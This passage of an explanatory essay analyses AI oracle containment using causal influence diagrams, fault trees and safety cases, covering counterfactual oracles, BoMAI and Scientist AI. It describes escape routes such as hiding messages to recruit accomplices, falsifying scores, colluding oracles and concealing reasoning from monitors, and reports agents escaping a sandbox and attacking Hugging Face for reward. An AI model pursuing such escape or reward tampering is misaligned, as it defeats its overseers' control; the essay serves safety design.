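Working out rewards by hand gets harder as a design gains parts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a graphical method for finding which events an agent may have reason to influence. Its example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become fitter. The program receives a step count from a fitness tracker but can't observe how active the person really is.

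A rectangle in the diagram stands for a decision, here the recommendation. An octagon stands for what the agent is trying to maximise, here the person's fitness. Circles stand for everything else, such as physical activity, the step count and the tracker's software. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and a dotted arrow into the decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

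An agent has an intervention incentive on an event if controlling that event would raise the best result it can expect. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forwards, leads from the event to the agent's reward. Before looking for a path, one deletes any dotted arrow that gives the agent no useful information. For example, the tracker also estimates walking distance from the step count alone, which gives the program no extra information and so no reason to alter the estimate. Better tracker software would make the step count more accurate, so the program does have an intervention incentive there.

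But the program can't rewrite the software, because no arrow leads from its recommendation to the software. An agent has both a motive and the means to cause an event only if a path runs from its decision to the event and on to its reward. Cohen and colleagues, who use these diagrams for BoMAI, call this an actionable incentive and note that Ryan Carey and others later called it a control incentive.

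Designers should look closely at events that the agent has a motive to influence but no apparent means of influencing, since the diagram may be missing a means. Everitt and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the machine run arbitrary code. A diagram of that game would probably leave out the arrow from the player's moves to the memory that holds the score.

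Their diagram of an ordinary oracle has four nodes: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. People read the answer, so it affects the world, and the reward depends on what happens there. This gives the path

answer → world → reward

The oracle may therefore have reason to change the world, for instance with a self-fulfilling prediction. The counterfactual oracle needs two diagrams, one for each result of the coin toss that decides whether people read its answer. If they read it, the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads to the reward and the oracle has no motive to change the world. If they don't, no arrow leads from the answer to the world, so the oracle can't use its answer to change the world, even though it has a motive to.

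### Every missing arrow is an assumption

The diagrams also help with the first step of the procedure, because an arrow that isn't there represents a claim that one thing can't affect another. Take the case in which nobody reads the answer, and add two nodes to Everitt and colleagues' diagram: the coin toss, and the record from which the scoring system gets the true result. In order of time, the six nodes are the question, the answer, the coin toss, the world, the record and the reward. Six nodes allow 15 forward arrows. The design uses six of these and needs the other nine to be absent, but only three of the nine would open a new path from the answer to the reward:

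| Missing arrow | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| answer → coin toss | The oracle can influence whether the operators erase its answer |
| answer → world | The hidden answer leaks |
| answer → record | The oracle can falsify the result it is scored against |

In the other case, when people do read the answer, an arrow from the world to the reward would be dangerous. The diagram has no such arrow, but one would appear if the shutdown failed and somebody could still give the oracle a reward.

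This search depends on how detailed the designers make the diagram. An answer that crashed the scoring program and left a perfect score on the display would follow the existing arrow from answer to reward, so the diagram would not show it as a separate risk. To expose this risk, the designers would have to give the scoring program its own node and ask what else an answer could do to it.

A single diagram for both results of the coin toss would mislead in the opposite direction. It would show the path from answer to world to reward, although the two arrows in that path are never present in the same run. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams represent such cases poorly. Their test checks whether any set of probabilities could create an incentive, so it may find one that the real probabilities don't create.

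### Adding a leak to BoMAI's room

In Cohen and colleagues' diagram, the agent's action affects the room, which affects the reward. The room affects the outside world only after the operator leaves. The outside world can then affect the next episode's room and rewards, but the agent isn't trying to maximise those later rewards.

Suppose a faulty cable lets a signal out during an episode. This adds an arrow from the room to the outside world, but the new path stops there, because nothing outside can affect the room until the episode ends. The agent still has no reason to use the cable. If the cable also carries signals inwards, it adds an arrow back, and the path is complete:

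action → room → outside world → reward

The agent may now have reason to recruit an accomplice. In the cancer researcher's ten-step episode, an honest proposal earned 0.8 in each of six steps, or 4.8 in total. Suppose a proposal containing a message to an accomplice earns only 0.5 a step, or 3 in total, unless the accomplice raises all ten rewards to 1. The message is worth sending if the chance of success is above about 26%. If the agent can hide the message in a proposal that earns 0.79 a step, a chance of about 1% is enough.

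A designer who supposed only one assumption false at a time would have missed this, because neither arrow is dangerous alone. Designers therefore also have to test combinations of false assumptions. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, and it is sensible to start with pairs in which both assumptions depend on the same cable, computer or person.

The stored rewards are more exposed, because the agent's action already reaches the outside world when the operator leaves. One new arrow, from the outside world to the computer's memory, would complete a path from the action to the rewards.

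### The three designs side by side

The table applies the procedure to the main assumptions of each design.

| Design | Assumption | What its failure changes | How sudden the loss is | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Erased answers stay hidden | A forecast can affect the outcome it is scored on | Gradual for one question, but possibly sudden for several | Persuading readers in unerased runs earns nothing |
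| Counterfactual oracle | The scoring system is out of reach | A false answer can get a perfect score | Sudden, once the oracle finds a way | Persuading readers in unerased runs earns nothing |
| Counterfactual oracle | The oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer | A reader's reaction can bring reward | Sudden, above the leak threshold | Erased runs still reward honesty, but they are rare |
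| Counterfactual oracle | The oracle can't foresee the erasure | The answers that people read no longer need to be honest | Sudden | Escape still earns nothing |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Only listed answers leave the box | The oracle can send messages that nobody has approved | Gradual at first, but the number of messages doubles with every bit | Any limit on the total size of the leak |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Every listed answer is harmless | One permitted answer leads to escape | Sudden | None once people act on that answer |
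| Low-bandwidth oracle | Operators settle each reward before the next question | Short answers can combine into a long message | Quick, as two 5-bit answers make 1,024 messages | Operators can judge each new list in the light of earlier answers |
| BoMAI | No signal leaves the room and affects it again during an episode | Outside events can raise the current reward | Sudden for the proof, though a narrow leak may be hard to exploit | The operator can still refuse to cooperate |
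| BoMAI | Nobody can alter the stored rewards | Events after the episode can raise its reward | Sudden once the agent believes in the alteration | The memory penalty, until enough alterations cancel it |
| BoMAI | The rewards are final before the door opens | The agent can earn reward by sending the operator on an errand | Sudden | The time limit on the episode |

The low-bandwidth oracle has the least protection if containment breaks. It has an incentive to escape even when everything works, so it could exploit a breach immediately. A counterfactual oracle that could leak its answers would still need a way to benefit from them.

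Greater capability weakens some of these assumptions much more than others. BoMAI's rewards are final before the door opens because of a lock and a simple rule, which give even a more intelligent agent little to exploit. The assumption that a list of approved answers is harmless becomes less reliable, because a more capable oracle may see consequences that the people who approved the answers couldn't.

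Operators may also find some failures hard to recognise. A counterfactual oracle that could foresee the erasure of its answer would be accurate only in erased runs, so operators could check for cheating by comparing its accuracy in those runs with its accuracy when people read the answer. But the two figures also differ for an oracle that works correctly, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, the 26 companies would make profits from 0 to 25 if nobody published a forecast, and an honest published forecast raises each profit by 30%. A perfectly trained oracle would therefore have an average squared error of 0 in erased runs and about 19 in the others. Operators would have to correct for the market's reaction before they could treat a gap as evidence of cheating.

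### How the chances combine

If a design depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With 20 such assumptions, it is about 82%.

Repeated use further lowers the chance that containment holds, and by a large amount. A box that holds 99.9% of the time per episode has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving 1,000 independent episodes. For a 95% chance of surviving all 1,000, the box could fail only about once in 19,500 episodes. The operators would need to see about 58,000 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low, and the result would apply only to an oracle like the one they had tested.

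Multiplying these probabilities assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The result is wrong if there is a common cause, meaning a single fault that breaks several things together. If the five assumptions could fail only together, all five would hold 99% of the time instead of 95%, but in the other 1% of cases every protection would fail at once.

A shared cause of failure does more damage when engineers count on a backup, as with the three barriers that had a flaw in common. A monitor adds little protection to a sandbox if one wrong network setting disables both.

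The figure for repeated episodes can also be too high or too low. If the 0.1% is the chance that the builders left a permanent flaw in the box, the box has a 99.9% chance of surviving all 1,000 episodes, because it was either sound or faulty from the start. If instead the failure rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every 100 episodes as the developers improve the oracle, the chance of surviving 500 episodes is about 4%, compared with 61% at a constant rate.

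### Fault trees and hazard analysis

Engineers in other fields have long used fault trees to track such combinations. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

One possible accident with BoMAI is that outside events raise the agent's reward. This can happen in three ways: a signal gets out and its effects get back in, somebody alters the stored rewards, or the door opens too early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outward leak and an inward leak each have a 1% chance, altered rewards have a 0.1% chance, and the lock is reliable enough to ignore. If the two leaks are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%, a tenth of the chance of altered rewards. If they share a cable and so always happen together, the chance of both is 1%, ten times the chance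 of altered rewards. So engineers need to know whether the leaks share a cable before deciding what to repair.

Hazard analysis works in the other direction, from the failure of one part of a system to the harm it could do. In the chemical industry, engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe with a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse", and ask what each would mean there. This could help an oracle's designers find assumptions they hadn't thought to list. "No shutdown" is obvious, but "late shutdown" describes an oracle still running when somebody reads its answer, and "more copies" suggests an erased forecast that survives in a backup.

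Neither technique was designed for an oracle. A valve's past failure rate is a fair guide to how often it will fail, but an oracle with a motive to escape would look for the branch of the tree that was easiest to exploit, so the probability of each failure would change with the oracle's capability.

### Safety cases for AI training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI systems and says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This matters for oracles because their boxes also have to hold during training.

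OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after its containment failures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

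OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. Several deal with the points in the procedure's fourth step. Developers would use partly trained models to attack the sandbox and every service a model could reach, such as a cache of web pages, which amounts to a search for missing arrows. They would also keep the record of an agent's actions in storage that nobody can edit, so the agent couldn't hide a failure from its operators.

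Another guideline is to keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that a flaw in the grading doesn't also disable the monitoring. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave its real plans out, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss those plans.

OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with a veto, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several vetoes are better than one if the reviewers notice different problems, but they add little if all the reviewers rely on the same false statement about the network.

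The September 20 escape shows what the procedure could add. OpenAI meant to keep the agent off the live internet and had monitoring in place in case it got out. If the network restrictions fail and the monitoring works, the monitor raises an alert, but stopping the agent still depends on the automatic shutdown, which failed. Working through this case on paper would have given a reason to test the shutdown beforehand. Under the new guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, and that mechanism needs the same test.

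OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection that are meant to make the company less dependent on any one of them. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. During training, though, OpenAI still depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be sure of a model's alignment. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently.

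Outside evaluators have begun to test parts of the argument claim by claim. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan of Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' safeguards:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to do so.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them into it.
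- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the last claim, about detection, is false, the tests and the record of internal use might look clean because nobody could see the subversion. The evidence for the second and third claims would then lose much of its value. The four claims are therefore not independent, and the detection claim deserves the hardest test.

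Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote that post, thinks the evaluators are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Earlier, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but expected them to be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them.

### What the procedure can miss

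People can test only the assumptions they have listed. The precautions Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017, for example, didn't cover a scheme where two counterfactual oracles help each other by hiding designs in their forecasts.

A causal influence diagram wouldn't have revealed that scheme either. Everitt and colleagues note that their method assumes agents consider only what their choices cause. Two oracles that reason alike might coordinate even though no arrow in the diagram connects them.

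Their method also assumes a perfectly rational agent. They accept that this is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as a guide to what agents will tend towards as they become more intelligent. The assumption suits a safety argument that must still hold as AI becomes more capable, but is less suitable for predicting the mistakes of current systems.

A diagram also shows the world as it is, so it can miss what an agent would do because of a false belief. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were mistaken about what the scorer would check. An accurate diagram of the test would have shown that they had little to gain from the attack, even though they believed it could lead to a higher reward.

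Cohen and colleagues draw the same lesson from BoMAI, which needed the memory penalty even though its diagram looked safe. Everitt and colleagues suggest diagrams that also represent agents' beliefs. Designers could then repeat the procedure for a sound box that the oracle believes is leaky. They would still have to guess which false beliefs to include, because a trained network doesn't come with a list of them.

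## Can an oracle be made safe without relying on a box?

A flaw in the box matters less if the oracle inside has no incentive to escape, and several researchers have tried to design such oracles. A simple way to judge their proposals is to ask what would keep the system harmless if it ran on an ordinary computer with an internet connection.

### A predictor without a reward

The counterfactual oracle does not need a reward. Armstrong concluded in 2019, in reply to a question from Christiano, that a plain sequence predictor, which only continues a series of observations, would do the same job. The predictor receives a record of past observations and predictions, in which a special message, *e*, marks each erasure. It then makes every new prediction as if *e* came next, although people will usually read the result.

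In the simulated market, the oracle would announce a profit of 6, while a predictor that allowed for its readers' reactions would announce 10.5. Armstrong finds the first number much easier to interpret because it is what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. The operators can also use the gap of 4.5 between the two numbers to see how far an announcement could move the profit.

This predictor has no reward to take control of, but Armstrong still describes it as boxed. If erased forecasts leak, the records marked *e* will include the effects of the leaks, and the predictor will learn from those effects too. Outside a box, it would have no reason to escape its computer, provided that training had produced a pure predictor and not a network with its own goal.

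Armstrong also sketched a version that uses a causal model and can ignore any route of influence that its designers name. Let *b* stand for what happens along that route, with possible values β₁, β₂ and so on, and let *â* be a harmless default answer. The system picks the answer *a* with the highest value of

Σᵢ P(*b* = βᵢ | *â*) × 𝔼(S | *b* = βᵢ, *a*)

Suppose *b* records whether the market panics, and the chance of panic is 5% if the oracle's answer is blank. An honest forecast of 6 leaves that chance unchanged, and scores 0.9 if the market stays calm and 0 if it panics. A forecast of 0 raises the chance of panic to 90%, and scores 1 if the market panics and 0.2 if it doesn't. An ordinary oracle announces 0 because its expected score is 0.92, compared with 0.855 for the honest forecast. Armstrong's formula uses the 5% chance for both forecasts, which cuts the value of announcing 0 to 0.24,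 below the honest forecast's 0.855. Safety then depends on a list of forbidden routes instead of a box, and the oracle can still exploit any route the designers forgot to list.

### Erasing the answer only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds several safety mechanisms on a related idea. The system learns a model of the real world, and its program then changes that model in a way the designers chose. The system works out which action would be best in the changed world and takes that action in the real one. Holtman introduces the idea with a dice game in which one die has a six on every side. The purpose of the changed game is to specify a calculation, so it isn't a mistaken theory about real dice.

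Holtman applies the method to an emergency stop button and a counterfactual oracle, among other things. For the investor's question, the system would calculate the best forecast for a changed world in which nobody reads it, then print that forecast in the real world, where she does read it. Nobody has to erase any real answers, so every question gets a reply.

This improves on the original design, in which the oracle gains from manipulation once a leak is likely enough. Holtman's system plans in a model of the world that has no readers, so it gains nothing from influencing them, even if the real box leaks. But the designers must remove every reader from the model. If they remove the investor and forget the engineer who checks the backups, the system may choose an answer for its effect on the engineer.

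The method also removes a way to test the planning model. If people read every forecast, there are no results from cases where nobody read it, so an error in the model could go unnoticed. Operators could keep a few real erasures to check for such errors.

This design replaces the box with an assumption that the program plans with the changed model. Holtman devotes a separate section to protecting the "compute core", the part of the machine that turns its inputs into decisions. If the core stays intact, a box is a second protection against bad planning models and outside interference. But somebody still has to keep the core intact, and nobody knows how to find and edit a separate planning model inside today's large neural networks.

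### How Scientist AI would learn

The most ambitious proposal is to train a system that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offered such a system, Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to the agents that AI companies are building. LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

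Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, contrasts this approach with earlier work on containing a finished superintelligence.

The first step is to rewrite the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. For the Predictor, a program would sort every record into one of two kinds. Measurements, proven theorems and results of computer calculations would count as facts. Everything else would become a statement of who said what, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upwards would become the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025.

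The Predictor then has to account for these records. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes reasons why somebody made a claim, which must always include that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each reason a probability. People can therefore ask whether the Earth accelerates upwards and get the Predictor's own estimate, not a guess at what the society would say.

The target for all these probabilities is

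P_n(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D_n)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is its context, P₀ is a set of starting beliefs and D_n is the fixed training data. For example, suppose a rumour starts with a 1% chance of being true, and a blogger would repeat it 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the blogger repeats it, the correct probability that it is true is about 14%. The training error is zero only when the Predictor matches the target on every question.

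In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the approach only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. That is still a lot of work. Bengio and his colleagues state what the sorting program must achieve but don't supply one, and their design requires developers to train the Predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model.

### Why it should have no motive to influence the world

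LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who wants to predict Brazil's World Cup results accurately. If he plays for Brazil, he can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward or select a Predictor for what its answers cause after release. Developers can't choose between two saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true, because that would favour a version that influenced events to match its forecasts. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

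The Predictor learns from data that its developers fixed beforehand, so, like the counterfactual oracle, it can't improve its score by changing the result. It forecasts the future using the causes it has learned from the past.

A small example shows what the formal version of this requirement prevents. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one each turn. The Predictor announces the chance of an upward step, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. To push the number towards 10, a Predictor would announce 75% at every value below 10, including 5 and −5. But up and down are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 75% at 5 must announce 25% at −5, which pushes the number away from 10.

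The protection is limited even here, because the Predictor could still push the number towards 0 from both sides. It also weakens when the world has fewer such symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many a realistic case would have.

Scientist AI still permits predictions that make themselves true, but it moves the choice among them from the neural network to the Scaffold, a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit. The Scaffold searches for an answer that would remain correct after its release. In the simulated market, the equivalent forecast is 10.5, which the counterfactual oracle avoids.

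The Scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it releases an answer and if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

Answers that pass this test one at a time may still be dangerous together. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 0.005. If these increases add together, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone must check the total separately.

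### What the safety theorem leaves open

Even with a harmless target, training might produce a dangerous Predictor before it gets there. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit despite the Scaffold's checks. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

They define these terms by grouping all possible Predictors by training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

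The proof is short because it assumes that C_bad is finite, so nearly everything depends on how large the two numbers are. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

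They warn that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anybody, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, the share would be 1%.

C_bad is just as uncertain. Accurate networks are also extremely rare before training, but training finds them because the error score guides it towards them. The score doesn't directly guide training towards dangerous networks, which is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad. This argument would fail if something that helps a network predict well also made it likely to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either number directly, and that a search for dangerous Predictors could disprove a claim that they are rare but couldn't confirm it.

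### Does predicting agents bring agency back?

To predict people and other AI systems, the Predictor has to represent their goals and plans. It must also predict the effects of its own answers, so it needs some representation of itself. Critics fear that a network able to do this could end up using the same mechanisms to pursue goals of its own.

Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, replies that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. The comparison shows that understanding a goal is different from having it, but it doesn't show which a particular training run will produce. Bengio and colleagues add that an honest Predictor would help even if the data suggested a hidden agent was at work. It would predict the harm the agent might do, and the Scaffold would withhold more answers.

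The remaining objection is that the Predictor might be dishonest. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it has internally worked out "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the Predictor might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The 2026 safety case is more cautious and allows that a process inside the network might give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such distortions would need the rare, coordinated errors covered by their theorem, so this objection also depends on the two unknown numbers.

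Users can also reintroduce agency from outside the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities. Somebody with unrestricted access could therefore ask it, word by word, what a skilled hacker would type next, and have a program type its honest answers into a real computer. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues more broadly that the proposal does not fully address the consequences of success.

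Bengio and colleagues agree that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent, and leave the safety of such systems to later work. They see these systems as an answer to the worry that a passive predictor couldn't compete, since explicit code could run searches and use tools without changing the Predictor. But a company might get better results by training the Predictor itself on feedback from live use, and the safety case would then no longer apply. Commercial pressure could therefore lead a company to change the training, just as it could lead one to open a box.

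### Where Scientist AI still needs a box

If the training worked, a Predictor on an open computer would do nothing until somebody asked it a question. It keeps no memory between questions and has no preference about what happens next. A thief could delete the Scaffold's checks, though, so its owners would still need a box to keep other people out.

Containment matters more during training. The data must stay fixed, nobody may tamper with the scores, and the effects of released answers must not influence which version the developers keep. These are boxing assumptions about the training process. They are easier to satisfy than those for a tool-using agent, because a predictor that learns from stored records doesn't need the internet. They also depend on ordinary discipline, since a manager who kept whichever version customers liked best would violate the last assumption even if every technical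 control held.

LawZero relies on more than the absence of goals. In a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and that they aim to limit the first two. Limiting affordances is much of what a box does. *AI Safety* (2026) also recommends adding partly independent controls to the Predictor. For example, if an agent proposed a software patch, the system would allow it only if the predicted risks fell below set limits.

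If the safety argument is right, a box is a second layer of protection for a finished Predictor. Nobody can assume that yet, because the safety case lists tests of its main assumptions as future work. Until developers have trained and tested such a system, they would need to contain it as if it might have goals.

### Mathematical oracles

Another approach is to limit an oracle to one subject. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive mathematical oracles. They want to connect these systems with theorem provers, which check each step of a proof against basic axioms. They chose mathematics partly because everyday question-answering systems work so differently from one another that rigorous analysis is hard.

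A computer algebra system is harmless without a box when people use it only for algebra, but it can still be wrong. One that simplifies √(*x*²) to *x* gives −3 instead of 3 when *x* is −3. Sarma and Hay warn that a more general AI containing such a system might exploit the flaw to mislead its user. A theorem prover could catch the error by requiring a proof that covers negative numbers.

Here safety depends largely on a reliable proof checker instead of the box. But as *AI and World Models* (2026) points out, any proof that a machine is safe in the real world also depends on a model of that world. A checker can confirm that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength, but it can't confirm that the builders used that steel.

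Restricting an oracle to one subject protects people only if the restriction limits what the system can do. A theorem prover that searches for proofs by fixed rules can do little else. A general AI that its owners use only for mathematics might still attack the proof checker or choose among valid proofs for their effect on readers, so its safety would again depend on the box.

### Chess oracles

In the 2020 paper *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues instead aim to learn how to use advice that may be dishonest. They suggest creating four chess programs: a player, its opponent, a friendly adviser and an adviser that wants the player to lose. The player would train with the two advisers, while the opponent would probably train by playing against itself. The player knows the chance of getting each adviser but not which one it has.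 It commits to a move before it sees the advice, then either keeps that move or switches to a suggested one, so experimenters can see exactly when advice changes the player's move.

Researchers could measure how likely an adviser must be to be friendly before a player should follow its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%, because the player would have to ignore more advisers. The threshold also depends on how badly the player needs help. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which. A guess wins 10% of the time, so the player should follow any adviser with more than a 10% chance of being friendly, even if the adviser is probably lying.

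The hostile adviser would be harmless even on an open computer, because all it can do is make someone lose a chess game. Its safety comes entirely from its narrow abilities, and better advisers may not stay so narrow. To fool human players, a program has to learn which bad moves look good to them, and even a friendly program has to learn which good moves they will trust. Both would be learning about human psychology as well as chess, and that knowledge could be useful for manipulating people outside the game.
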